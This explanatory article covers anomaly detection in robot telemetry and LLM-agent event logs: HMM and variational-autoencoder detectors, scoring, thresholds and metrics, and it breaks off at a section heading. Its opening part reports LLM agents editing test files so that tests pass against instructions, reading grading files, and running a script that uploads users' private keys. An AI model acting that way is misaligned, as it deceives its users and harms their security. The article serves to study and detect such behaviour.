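# Anomaly detection in the execution traces of robots, autonomous vehicles and LLM agents

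## What is an anomaly in an execution trace?

Anomaly detection is the search for patterns in data that depart from expected behaviour. Statisticians have studied it since the nineteenth century, and it is now used to find card fraud, tumours, network break-ins and failing spacecraft parts. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) surveys this history and these applications, and later work still uses its vocabulary.

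Anomaly detection has more recently been applied to robots, autonomous vehicles and LLM agents. An LLM agent is a large language model that pursues a task by choosing actions in a loop. Each action is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. All of these systems leave an execution trace, the time-ordered record of what a system sensed, computed or did during a run. A trace of numerical measurements taken at regular intervals, such as speed or motor torque, is called telemetry. A trace of discrete events, such as tool calls, log messages or system calls (a program's requests to the operating system), is called an event log.

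The table below shows invented telemetry from a robot beside an invented event log from an LLM agent. The robot is carrying a parcel down a corridor. The agent's user has asked it to fix a software bug without changing the tests.

| Row | Robot: time | Robot: speed (m/s) | Robot: motor torque (N·m) | Agent: tool call | Agent: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:01 | 1.0 | 2.1 | read file `dates.py` | 212 lines |
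| 2 | 10:00:02 | 1.0 | 1.9 | run tests | 1 of 40 fails |
| 3 | 10:00:03 | 1.1 | 2.0 | edit file `dates.py` | saved |
| 4 | 10:00:04 | 0.7 | 5.6 | run tests | 1 of 40 fails |
| 5 | 10:00:05 | 1.0 | 2.0 | edit file `test_dates.py` | saved |
| 6 | 10:00:06 | 1.0 | 2.1 | run tests | all 40 pass |

An observer of the robot can record only what its sensors measure. No sensor detects the cable on the floor that the wheel hit in row 4, so the observer has to infer it from the torque. For the agent, the observer can record each call, its arguments, its result and its timing, but the agent's reasons are harder to get. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, results and timings, while fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions behind an action. Outsiders may have no access to either. *TraceAegis*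 (2025), a detector for attacks on agents, therefore uses only tool inputs, tool outputs and the order of calls, which a network gateway can collect without access to the agent's prompts.

A single tool call can also cover many actions. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs a helper script, which reads the user's private keys and uploads them. The agent's own log contains one command but none of the files or network addresses involved. The paper's system records system calls and network traffic from outside the agent, which reveals the files and addresses.

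### Kinds of anomaly

Chandola and colleagues distinguish three kinds of anomaly. A point anomaly is a single value that is unusual compared with the rest of the data, such as the torque of 5.6 in row 4.

A contextual anomaly is a value that would be normal elsewhere but is odd where it occurs. Row 5 is an example, because programmers edit test files every day and only the user's instruction makes this edit wrong. *AgentGuard* (2026), which derives rules for coding agents from anomalies that people have reviewed, uses much the same example. To find such cases, a detector needs some attributes that define the context and others to judge within it. For the robot, it could judge speed in the context of location, since 1.0 m/s is fine in a corridor and alarming inside a lift. Somebody has to decide which attributes count as context. If the log omits the user's instruction, a detector has nothing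 to compare row 5 with.

A collective anomaly is a group of events that is unusual even though each event in it is ordinary. For example, a single post on a wiki is unremarkable, but in September 2026 researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026).

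A detector built for one kind of anomaly can fail completely on another. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) first tried turning each step of an agent's run into a list of numbers, averaging the lists, and looking for runs whose average was an outlier. Averaging diluted the odd steps, so faulty runs looked like valid ones. Comparing each run with its task worked better but still ignored the order of the steps.

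### Unusual versus harmful

None of these definitions mentions damage. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Robotic Missions* (Chirayil Nandakumar, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) describes a harmless anomaly, in which a robot's learned planner picks a path the robot has never taken before and the robot still reaches its goal in about the usual time. In *Detecting Anomalies in the Behavior of Autonomous Robots*, Azzalini (2022) prefers "anomaly" to "fault" partly because a robot can behave unexpectedly without failing, and an operator may still want to know.

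Harmful behaviour can also look entirely usual, as the key-stealing script does in the agent's own log, and this is a worse problem. Attackers can disguise their activity this way deliberately. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) lists possible signs that an AI system is operating outside human control. It rates round-the-clock, inhumanly fast activity as a low-value sign because such activity is easy to mimic.

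| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | The robot takes its normal route. No alarm, rightly. | An ordinary-looking command runs a script that steals keys. No alarm. |
| Unusual | The robot takes a new route and arrives on time. An alarm costs the operator some attention. | A jammed wheel drives up the torque. An alarm, rightly. |

A detector of unusual behaviour can only distinguish the upper row from the lower. Better recording can move a case from one row to the other. For example, the key theft no longer looks like an ordinary command if the log includes system calls. An agent's bad habits are harder to detect. Bühler and colleagues ran an agent three times on each of 77 tasks. Among the tasks where all three runs passed their tests, the agent did things unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and read the files used for grading in 7%. A detector that treated those successful runs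 as normal would accept this behaviour.

Research on LLM agents often uses the word "anomaly" to mean an error. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) applies it to anything that interrupts a task or keeps it from finishing properly. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to failed tasks, wasted steps and failures to stop. Under these definitions, a mistake that an agent makes in every run is an anomaly, but the robot's new route is not. Wang and colleagues use the word in a sense closer to the older one, a departure from normal or expected behaviour. Engineers call the behaviour that is normal for a given system and task "nominal behaviour".

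### Ways to build a detector

Engineers can write rules for anomalies by hand. Such rules are easy to explain, but they miss anything the engineers did not think of. Azzalini describes systems that tie each known fault to a symptom, and others that compare measurements with predictions from experts' equations for how every component should behave. Both need a lot of expert labour. Bühler and colleagues wrote rules about system calls, such as a ban on reading private keys. The rules flagged four of five categories of attack planted in agents' instruction packages, with no false alarms across 50 runs.

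The second option is supervised learning, which trains a model on labelled examples of normal and faulty runs. Liu and colleagues did this for LLM agents. They took correct runs, inserted an error at one step, such as a wrong tool or a pointless loop, and had a language model continue from there. The resulting dataset has 63,484 runs, half of them faulty. People who checked a sample of 500 agreed with the assigned type of anomaly 96.2% of the time. If the labels distinguish types of fault, the detector can also name the fault. But it can only be relied on for faults resembling those in its training set, and synthetic faults are limited to those somebody thought to insert.

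The third option is to learn from nominal runs alone, confusingly known as semi-supervised learning. The detector builds a nominal model, a learned description of nominal behaviour, and flags whatever lies far from it. (Unsupervised methods drop the labels altogether and assume that anomalies are rare in the data.)

This third option suits systems that rarely fail, because their ordinary operation produces plenty of nominal runs to train on and little else. Azzalini points out that the logs of a satellite, or of any system built for very high reliability, may contain no faults at all, however much one spends on labelling. The case for this option is even stronger when faults are unforeseen. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) considers a robot reaching for a door handle while somebody blocks its camera. Nobody can list every such event in advance, so the paper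 treats any deviation from nominal execution as an anomaly.

The drawback is that the nominal runs have to cover the whole range of normal behaviour, which Chandola and colleagues consider very difficult. Any normal behaviour they leave out will set off a false alarm. This should be a bigger problem for LLM agents than for a robot on a fixed route, since an agent can often solve the same task in several acceptable ways. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes agent monitoring as still relying mainly on written rules and on language models told what to look for, and this problem may be one reason why. The options can also be combined. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) sorts an inspection robot's runs into successes, known failures and unknown anomalies.

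### From recording to alarm

Detectors that learn from nominal runs mostly work through the same stages, and the robot's torque is enough to show them.

1. Recording. The robot logs one torque reading per second.
2. Features. The detector takes a window, the stretch of most recent observations that it scores together, and reduces it to a few numbers. Here the window holds three readings and the only feature is their mean, *x*. For an event log the features might be counts of each tool, or of which tool follows which. Such counts stay manageable, since *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) found only 6 to 42 distinct kinds of activity in agents' traces.
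3. Nominal model. Suppose that over many nominal runs the window mean averages *μ* = 2.0 N·m, with a standard deviation of *σ* = 0.3.
4. Anomaly score. This number says how far the window departs from the nominal model. A simple choice is *s* = |*x* − *μ*| / *σ*. For rows 2 to 4, *x* is 3.17 and *s* is 3.9.
5. Threshold and alarm. With a threshold of 3, the score of 3.9 raises an alarm.

Small choices in this chain determine what the detector can find. A long window, for example, suits slow changes but can hide short ones. With ten readings in the window, nine of them at 2.0, the same spike raises the mean only to 2.36. Longer averages also vary less in nominal runs, so *σ* might fall to 0.16. The score would then be 2.25, which is too low to raise an alarm.

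The threshold also involves a trade-off, because a lower one catches more anomalies but flags more normal windows. One way to set it is to score normal runs kept out of training and choose the level that 99% of their windows stay below. About one normal window in a hundred will then raise a false alarm, or 36 an hour for a robot scored every second.

Online detection scores a run while it is in progress, early enough to stop the robot at row 4. Offline detection scores a run after it has ended and can use the whole trace.

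### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 runs, of which 50 are anomalous.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous runs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Nominal runs | 38 | 912 | 950 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are real anomalies, here 40 of 78, or 51%. Recall is the share of real anomalies that raise an alarm, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm, here 38 of 950, or 4%. Almost half the alarms are false despite this low rate, because the base rate, the share of all cases that are anomalous, is only 5%.

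F1 is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which is 0.625 here. It is low if either number is low, so a detector that raises an alarm on everything has a low F1 when anomalies are rare.

All four numbers change with the threshold, but AUC (also written AUROC) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means that every anomaly scores higher than every normal case. This makes AUC convenient for comparing detectors but less informative about a detector in use, which needs a threshold. For this reason, *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) suggests that evaluating the alarms themselves may make more sense.

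All these figures also depend on how the people who labelled the runs defined an anomaly. An alarm on the robot's harmless new route counts as a correct detection under Azzalini's definition but as a false alarm under the one in *A Survey on AgentOps*.

### Explanation and change

An operator cannot decide what to do from a score of 3.9 alone. In the torque example, the reason for the score is easy to find because the only feature is too high. With dozens of sensors, or a neural network in place of the mean, the operator may get an alarm with no indication of its cause. Wang and colleagues treat diagnosis as a separate task from detection, but an operator deciding whether to stop a robot needs some of both. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a paper on security logs, likewise calls for assessments that people can interpret.

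Normal behaviour also changes. When the robot gets new tyres or a company replaces the language model inside its agent, the old nominal model is wrong from then on. Such a lasting change in nominal behaviour is called drift. A detector that never updates will keep raising alarms after such a change. If a detector updates continually, anomalous behaviour that persists for long enough becomes part of the baseline and the alarms stop. *From Noise to Signal* describes this problem in existing security tools.

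## How can a small statistical model learn a robot's normal behaviour?

The torque detector in the previous section describes a whole run with one mean and one standard deviation. That is enough for a robot rolling down a corridor, but many robots have tasks with several phases. A boat surveying a lake in parallel lanes might head north, then east, then south, then east again. Its average heading would be roughly east, which is wrong for every northbound and southbound leg. A useful model of normal behaviour therefore has to describe each phase separately.

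In *HMMs for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Robots*, Azzalini, Castellini and colleagues (2020) model a robot's normal behaviour with a hidden Markov model (HMM), which has so few parameters that a single normal run can be enough to fit it. They built two detectors on the model, one that scores a sliding window while the robot works and one that compares whole runs afterwards.

### Learning the phases of a task

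An HMM models the robot as being in one of *K* hidden states at any time. At each time step, the robot either stays in its state or moves to another, with transition probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each state also has an emission distribution, which gives the probability of the measurements in that state. Azzalini and colleagues use a multivariate Gaussian, so each state has a mean for every variable and a covariance matrix. The matrix holds the variance of each variable and how much each pair rises and falls together.

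The transition probabilities determine how long a state lasts. If a robot records its sensors once a second and has a 98% chance of staying in its state at each step, it will stay for 50 seconds on average.

The Baum–Welch algorithm fits the model without needing labelled states. It starts from a guess at the parameters and uses it to calculate how probable each state is at each moment of the nominal run. It then recalculates every state's mean, covariance and transition probabilities, weighting each observation by the state's probability at that moment. Repeating these two steps raises the likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to the data, until it levels off.

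Extra states nearly always improve the fit, so likelihood alone is not enough to choose how many to use. Azzalini and colleagues choose the number with the lowest Bayesian information criterion, *p* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*, where *p* is the number of parameters, *n* the number of observations and *L* the likelihood. For a robot with seven variables, a model with three states has 50 parameters and one with four has 71, if the covariances between different variables are fixed at zero. With 6,900 observations, adding the fourth state would lower the criterion only if it raised ln *L* by more than about 93.

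### Scoring a window

The online detector goes through these steps each time a new observation arrives:

1. Take the window of the last *w* observations.
2. Find the likeliest sequence of states behind them with the Viterbi algorithm. Three states and 50 observations allow 3⁵⁰ sequences, but the algorithm only has to keep the best sequence ending in each state and extend it one step at a time.
3. Pick the state that occurs most often in that sequence, and set aside the observations that belong to other states.
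4. Fit a Gaussian to the remaining observations by calculating their mean and covariance.
5. Calculate the squared Hellinger distance between this Gaussian and the nominal Gaussian of the same state. This is the anomaly score.
6. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold.

The state serves as the context here, so the detector compares a boat on a southbound leg only with earlier southbound legs. However, the score does not depend on whether the robot should be in that state. A boat that turned round halfway along a northbound lane would soon count as southbound, and its score could stay low if it then travelled south in the usual way.

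The squared Hellinger distance between two probability densities *f* and *g* is ½ ∫ (√*f* − √*g*)² d*x*. It is 0 if the densities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. For two Gaussians with means *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, the integral has an exact solution:

*H*² = 1 − [(det Σ₁ · det Σ₂)^(1/4) / (det *M*)^(1/2)] · exp[−⅛ (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)ᵀ *M*⁻¹ (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)], where *M* = (Σ₁ + Σ₂) / 2

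The fraction compares the spreads of the two Gaussians, and the exponential compares their means relative to those spreads. (The 2020 paper prints *μ*₁ + *μ*₂ in the first bracket, which can produce negative distances. Castellini, Masillo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Data Augmentation for HMM-Based Anomaly Detection*, print the formula correctly.)

With a single variable, the determinants are just variances. Suppose a robot's nominal speed in some state has mean 1.0 and variance 0.04, and the speeds in the current window have mean 1.6 and the same variance. The equal variances make the fraction 1. The exponent is −⅛ × 0.6² / 0.04 = −1.125, and exp(−1.125) is about 0.32. The squared distance is therefore about 0.68.

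The table gives the score for this window and for some others, all against the same nominal speed.

| Window | Mean speed | Variance | Squared Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Slightly fast | 1.1 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Fast | 1.6 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Very fast | 2.2 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| Erratic | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Stuck sensor | 1.0 | 0.0001 | 0.68 |

Every reading from the stuck sensor is close to the nominal mean, so a detector that checked how probable each reading was would rate this window as more probable than a typical normal one. The Hellinger distance is large because the readings barely vary. This sensitivity to low variation could also cause false alarms, since a boat's speed on calm water may vary less over 50 seconds than over a whole day.

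### Bounded scores and thresholds

Earlier detectors based on HMMs mostly used the likelihood itself. They calculated the window's probability density under the nominal model and raised an alarm if it was too low, or equivalently if its negative logarithm was too high.

The negative log-likelihood has no upper limit. It grows with the length of the window and changes with the units of measurement, neither of which has anything to do with anomalies. Recording speed in centimetres per second instead of metres per second adds about 4.6 for every observation, or 230 for a window of 50, but leaves the Hellinger distance unchanged. An engineer can't tell whether a negative log-likelihood of 1,000 is bad without looking at scores from other runs, whereas a Hellinger distance of 0.68 always corresponds to the same degree of overlap between two distributions.

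This makes a threshold easier to interpret, but the engineer still has to choose one, and the right choice depends on how many sensors the robot has. If the variables are independent, their overlaps multiply, so seven variables that each have a squared distance of only 0.1 combine to give 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 0.52. A threshold of 0.5 is much stricter for a robot with many sensors than for one with few. The score also flattens out near 1, so a bad fault and a much worse one get nearly the same score.

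### Comparing whole runs

After a run ends, the offline detector fits a second HMM to it, with the same number of states as the nominal model, and compares the two models. Because it doesn't compare the observations directly, the runs can differ in length or start at different points. The likelihood of a whole run, by contrast, depends on its length.

Baum–Welch numbers the states arbitrarily, and state 1 might mean "north" in one model and "east" in the other. The detector therefore pairs them up first. It calculates the distance between every nominal state and every new one, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total. The score is then:

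*D* = Σᵢ *l*ᵢ · ½ [*H*²(*b*ᵢ, *b*′ᵢ) + (1/√2) √(Σⱼ (√*a*ᵢⱼ − √*a*′ᵢⱼ)²)]

Here *b*ᵢ is the emission distribution of state *i*, *a*ᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j*, and the primes mark the new run's model. The first term in the square brackets measures how much the sensor readings in the state have changed. The second is the Hellinger distance between the two sets of transition probabilities. The weight *l*ᵢ is the long-run share of time the nominal model spends in state *i*. These weights add to 1, so *D* is a weighted average between 0 and 1.

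Most earlier comparisons of HMMs used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. It can be arbitrarily large, and it has no exact formula for two HMMs. Azzalini and colleagues started from a published upper bound on this divergence, which adds an emission term to a transition term, and replaced both terms with bounded ones.

The formula squares the emission distance but not the transition distance, which makes small changes in transitions count for more. Suppose a state used to last 50 seconds on average and now lasts 100, and the robot always goes on to the same next state. The chance of staying in the state each second rises from 0.98 to 0.99, and the transition term is about 0.03. Squaring it would give less than 0.001. The unsquared term is still small, so the detector will mostly detect a slow robot through its speed readings.

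Azzalini and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold based on how much change is acceptable. In their example, a robot that behaves completely differently in one of three equally important states gets a score of about 1/3. The score is that high only if the transitions out of that state are also completely different. If those transitions are unchanged, the transition term is 0 and the score is 1/6.

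### The water drone

The main experiment used a boat about one metre long that monitors water quality on Lake Garda in Italy. It travelled the same planned path on 11 days, recording its heading, speed, acceleration, latitude, longitude and the power to its left and right propellers every second, for a total of 76,213 observations. An expert certified the first day as nominal, judged days 2 to 10 normal and labelled day 11 anomalous.

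Azzalini and colleagues fitted the nominal model to the data from day 1. Using the Bayesian information criterion, they selected three states, which correspond to moving up, down and to the right on the map. For the online detector, they chose a window of 50 observations after some trials. A window that is too short has too few observations to estimate a Gaussian reliably.

On day 2 the Hellinger score stayed low, while the negative log-likelihood was high on downward legs that looked regular. On day 11 the Hellinger score rose as the boat strayed from a downward leg and fell as it returned, but the negative log-likelihood rose and stayed high. The boat was also much too fast on its first upward leg. A map of its path does not show this, and the Hellinger score showed it more clearly than the negative log-likelihood did.

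On day 11, the Hellinger detector's AUC was 6% higher than the likelihood detector's. A third detector, which used only the probability of the state transitions in the window, did worse than both. Scoring a window took about 5 milliseconds.

The 6% comes from a single anomalous day, with no second one to check the choice of window on. The AUC uses thousands of windows, but neighbouring windows share 49 of their 50 observations and the day contained only a few separate faults. So the result shows that the Hellinger distance can do better than the likelihood, but gives little evidence of how often it will.

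For the offline comparison, Azzalini and colleagues fitted a separate HMM to each of the other ten days. The table shows how far two of these HMMs were from the day 1 HMM.

| State | Day 2 (normal) | Day 11 (anomalous) |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.0048 | 0.0063 |
| Down | 0.0052 | 0.2103 |
| Right | 0.0012 | 0.0258 |
| Total | 0.0112 | 0.2424 |

The downward state accounts for 87% of the distance on day 11. Its parameters show that the boat was slower than usual on these legs, stayed in the state for longer and varied more in its heading, so it was failing to hold a straight line.

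The upward state hardly changed, even though the online detector had found the first upward leg much too fast. The boat goes up and down the lake six times in a run, and averaging over all the upward legs would hide a fault in one of them. An operator who relied only on the offline score would have learned of the problem with the downward legs but missed the fast upward leg.

Azzalini and colleagues propose a rule of thumb for the threshold, which is the average distance between normal runs plus three standard deviations. Day 11's distance was 69 standard deviations above the average for days 2 to 10. If day 2 was typical, the rule gives a threshold of only about 0.02, far below the 1/3 in their example. So in practice the normal runs determine the threshold, even though the score has a fixed range. The figure of 69 is based on just nine normal distances and one anomalous day, whose departure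 from the planned path is obvious on a map.

### The home robot

The second experiment had more runs and more varied anomalies. It used Giraff-X, a robot that helps elderly people who live alone. The robot looks for the resident in the living room, bedroom and bathroom, suggests an activity and returns to its charger. In nine days of tests that simulated a month of use, it produced 149 runs, and an expert labelled 4 of them as anomalous.

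Azzalini and colleagues trained a nominal model for each of the three rooms on a single run and scored the remaining runs offline. All 4 anomalous runs had high distances and all the normal runs had low ones, so a single threshold could separate them. They could not test the online detector because the expert had labelled whole runs, not the moments when something was wrong.

Only one of the four was clearly a failure. The robot parked too close to some furniture and got stuck. In another run it moved faster than usual. In the other two, the resident was somewhere unexpected and the robot changed its path to find a suitable place to talk, as it should. The detector correctly flagged these runs as unusual, but an operator would have had nothing to fix.

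### Repetition and training data

Azzalini and colleagues conclude that a single run is enough to learn nominal behaviour, but that depends on how much the run repeats itself. In a full run, the boat makes six trips up and down the lake, each taking about 950 seconds, so the model sees each phase many times.

Azzalini later trained the online detector on shorter pieces of the drone data and measured F1, this time counting normal observations as the positive class. With 250 training observations, F1 was 0.025, meaning the detector flagged nearly all normal behaviour. F1 rose to 0.597 with 750 observations and 0.822 with 1,000. Once the training data covered a full trip up and down, adding more raised F1 only slightly, to 0.845 with 1,500 observations.

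Even these higher figures are less impressive than they look, because a detector that never raised an alarm would have had an F1 of 0.73 on the test run, which had 3,783 normal and 2,837 anomalous observations. On a flight of a small fixed-wing aircraft whose engine failed, the detector reached an F1 of 0.847 with 1,500 training observations, compared with 0.80 for never raising an alarm.

The detector also performs worse on larger robot datasets. In another of Azzalini's experiments, with a window of 10, it wrongly flagged 1.9% of the time steps before an anomaly on a partly simulated version of the drone data, 7.3% for a home-assistance robot and 16.9% for a robot patrolling an office. At one reading per second, 16.9% is about ten false alarms a minute. On the home robot's data, the detector took an average of 46 time steps to react. Azzalini attributes the delay to faults in the robot's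 speed, which the detector could not pick up because speed was not one of its variables.

Still, the method needs little data, which helps when good runs are scarce. Castellini and colleagues found that it did at least as well as several neural networks and a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the nominal data.

All these robots repeated a fixed job. *Modeling and Comparing Robot Behaviors for Anomaly Detection* (Azzalini, 2020) lists patrolling, monitoring and cleaning as the intended uses. For such jobs, an engineer can easily record a nominal run that covers everything the robot normally does, but no such run exists for a robot that takes a different route every day.

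### What the model assumes

A Gaussian has one peak, but the measurements in a state may have several. In the drone boat's "right" state, for example, the boat moves right at the top of its path and again at the bottom, so its position on the up–down axis forms two clusters. A Gaussian fitted to both has its mean between them, where the boat does not normally move right. On this variable alone, a boat that turned right halfway along a lane would score as more normal than one that turned in the proper place. Compass headings cause a similar problem, because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction but their average is 180°.

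Covariances are hard to estimate from short windows, because a full covariance matrix for seven variables has 28 separate entries and the detector may have fewer than 50 observations. For this reason, *HMM-based anomaly interpretation for intelligent robots in Industry 4.0* (Castellini, Morasso and Farinelli, 2022), which uses the same detector on a factory robot, sets all covariances between different variables to zero. The detector then misses faults that change only the relationship between variables. For instance, if the power to a boat's two propellers normally rises and falls together, the detector would miss the two drifting out of step as long as each stayed within its usual range.

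The offline detector also assumes that the new run has as many states as the nominal one. Suppose a robot does everything it normally does and then something new, such as spinning on the spot. The second model has no state left for the spinning, so it has to merge two old states or blend the spinning into one of them. The distance will probably rise, but the detector may attribute the change to the wrong state. A fault in a rare state can also have little effect on the score. A state that takes up 1% of the robot's time can add at most 0.01, however badly the robot behaves in it. Docking with a charger could easily be such a state.

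Azzalini planned to deal with two of these problems by giving each state a mixture of Gaussians and allowing the two models to have different numbers of states. The Hellinger distance has no exact formula for mixtures, so the mixtures would also have required a different distance. The 2022 thesis instead turns to neural networks, concluding that HMMs work well in many practical applications but that very complex tasks may need a more powerful model.

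## What do neural networks add to detection in telemetry?

The HMM in the previous section describes each phase of a task with a single Gaussian, so it captures only simple relationships between sensors. A neural network can learn far more complicated ones, across dozens of sensors. Most neural detectors learn to produce normal sensor readings, and the anomaly score is the size of their errors on new data.

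### Reconstruction and forecasting

A reconstruction network receives a window of readings and tries to output the same readings. A forecasting network receives earlier readings and predicts the next ones. Either way, the usual score is the mean squared error. For a window of *L* time steps from *C* sensors, it is

*s* = (1 / *LC*) Σᵢ Σⱼ (*x*ᵢⱼ − *x̂*ᵢⱼ)²

where *x*ᵢⱼ is the reading of sensor *j* at time *i* and *x̂*ᵢⱼ is the network's output for it. Take the corridor robot's torque readings of 1.9, 2.0 and 5.6, and suppose a reconstruction network returns 2.0, 2.0 and 2.4. The squared errors are 0.01, 0 and 10.24, so the score is 3.42. If the network returns 2.0 three times for the normal window 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0, the score is only 0.007.

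An autoencoder forces the window through a bottleneck to make it difficult for the network to simply copy its input, which would make reconstruction useless for detection. The encoder compresses the window into a few numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the window from them. Through training on normal data, the network comes to use those few numbers for whatever varies in that data. If a boat's two propellers always get equal power in normal data, one number is enough to store both. If a fault then sends 6 units to the left propeller and 2 to the right, the autoencoder might store the average and return 4 and 4, with a squared error of 4 for each. An HMM that does not model covariances could miss this fault.

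However, autoencoders are not trained to reconstruct faults badly. The training data contains no faults, so the network's output for a fault is a by-product of what it learned about normal data. If the bottleneck is too wide, the network may learn to copy any input, including faults. A fault can also have the same structure as normal data. *Diffuse to Detect* (Gong, Du and You, 2025) gives the example of a drone's engine failure, after which the readings may locally resemble normal flight. For instance, power and altitude fall together, as they also do in a planned descent.

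Gong and colleagues add a little random noise to the readings and have a network predict the noise instead of reconstructing the readings. On normal data the predictions look like Gaussian noise, and systematic departures from it indicate an anomaly.

A forecasting network can't copy the readings it is scored on, because its input contains only earlier readings. If it predicts a torque of 2.0 and the next reading is 5.6, the squared error is 12.96. But its errors are also large when normal behaviour is unpredictable, such as when a person takes manual control or the load on a machine changes. A sensor stuck at a plausible value can produce small errors despite the fault, because a constant is easy both to forecast and to reconstruct.

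Some detectors combine forecasting with reconstruction. *TGTV* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) divides the forecasting error by the probability of the readings under a reconstruction model, so the anomaly score rises when the error is large or the probability is low.

### Variational autoencoders

The size of an error is hard to interpret without knowing how much error is normal at that point in the task. For example, a boat's motor currents spike whenever it turns, and an autoencoder may reconstruct these spikes badly on every normal run.

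A variational autoencoder (VAE) deals with this by producing probability distributions. Its encoder turns the input *x* into a distribution over the compressed numbers *z*, known as the latent variables. Its decoder takes a sample of *z* and outputs a mean and a variance for each sensor. Training maximises

E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

The first term rewards the decoder for assigning high probability to the real readings. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution *q* and a fixed distribution *p*(*z*), usually a standard Gaussian. It keeps the encoder from scattering similar inputs across the latent space (the possible values of *z*).

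The anomaly score is the negative log-likelihood of the readings. For one sensor with reading *x*, predicted mean *μ* and predicted standard deviation *σ*, it is (*x* − *μ*)² / (2*σ*²) + ln *σ* + 0.92. A reading 0.5 away from the predicted mean scores 11.1 if the decoder predicts a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.7 if it predicts 0.5.

*A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder* (Park, Hoshi and Kemp, 2017) describes an early robot detector of this kind. The robot feeds people who cannot feed themselves and records 17 signals, including the sound level, the force on the spoon, the torque in seven joints and the position of the user's mouth. The encoder and decoder are LSTMs, networks that carry information from one time step to the next. To discourage the network from copying its input, the researchers added noise to the training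 inputs and trained it to recover the clean readings.

The detector's threshold also varies with the latent state. A separate regression model learns the expected score for each state in normal runs, and the detector raises an alarm when the actual score exceeds the expected one by a fixed margin. This caught more anomalies than a constant threshold did at the same false positive rate.

The dataset has 1,555 feeding attempts by 24 able-bodied people. Park and colleagues used 1,203 normal attempts only for initial training. The other 352 attempts came from eight people and included 160 staged anomalies of 12 types, such as a collision with the spoon or a frozen robot. They trained on seven of these people and tested on the eighth, repeating this for each person. The table shows the AUC.

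| Detector | 4 hand-made features | 17 raw signals |
|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | 0.743 | 0.738 |
| HMM with a likelihood score | 0.812 | training failed |
| Autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.801 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.800 | 0.808 |
| LSTM-based VAE | 0.856 | 0.871 |

With the same four features, a plain autoencoder was no better than the HMM, so the VAE's advantage of 0.044 came from its particular design rather than from being a neural network. Using all the raw signals added another 0.015, but that detector also had the 1,203 extra runs to learn from. The clearer benefit of using the raw signals is that nobody had to design the four features.

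### One labelled run

Azzalini, Bonali and Amigoni, in *A Minimally Supervised Approach Based on Variational Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection*, use a VAE in a different way. Their detector ignores the reconstruction error once training is over and looks only at where a run falls in the latent space. It works as follows:

1. Collect runs without labelling them. Some may contain anomalies.
2. Cut each run off after 10 time steps, after 20, after 30 and so on, and fill the missing part with zeros. Train the VAE on all these partial runs as well as the complete ones.
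3. Group the partial runs of each length into clusters in the latent space.
4. Add one run that an expert has labelled as normal. Any cluster that contains part of it counts as normal.
5. While the robot works, encode its run so far. Raise an alarm unless the result is close to a normal cluster for that stage.

Because of the partial runs, the latent space is organised by progress through the task. All runs of a simulated boat start at the same point in this space, since nothing distinguishes them yet. They split into three bundles on the first leg, as the boat leans left or right in some runs, and into nine as the second leg begins.

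The single normal run is only the labelled part of the data. The VAE learned from datasets of 238 to 463 runs, although Azzalini and colleagues say that as few as 6 were enough in their experiments. The detector also needs one labelled run for each type of normal behaviour, so a home robot that visited four rooms needed four.

The next table compares it with the HMM from the previous section and the robot-feeding detector. Delays are in time steps, and the false positive rate is the share of pre-anomaly steps that the detector flagged.

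| | Boat | Patrol robot | Home robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, HMM | 3.5 | 8.4 | 46.2 |
| Delay, feeding detector | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Delay, progress-based VAE | 0.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| False positives, HMM | 1.9% | 16.9% | 7.3% |
| False positives, feeding detector | 0% | 19.1% | 8.4% |
| False positives, progress-based VAE | 0% | 6.5% | 0.7% |

The progress-based VAE matched or beat both alternatives throughout. It was clearly faster on the boat, but on the other robots its lead over the feeding detector is small compared with the spread in delays. On the home robot, which had only 12 anomalous runs, the delays of 3.3 and 5.4 steps have standard deviations of 4.7 and 6.8. At a false positive rate of 6.5%, the patrol robot would still raise about four false alarms a minute.

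"Progress" here means the number of time steps since the start. If somebody holds a door shut and delays the robot by a minute, the detector will compare the robot with runs that are a minute further along. The detector therefore suits a robot with a fixed routine better than one that often has to wait for people.

### Drones and the Sentinel transformer

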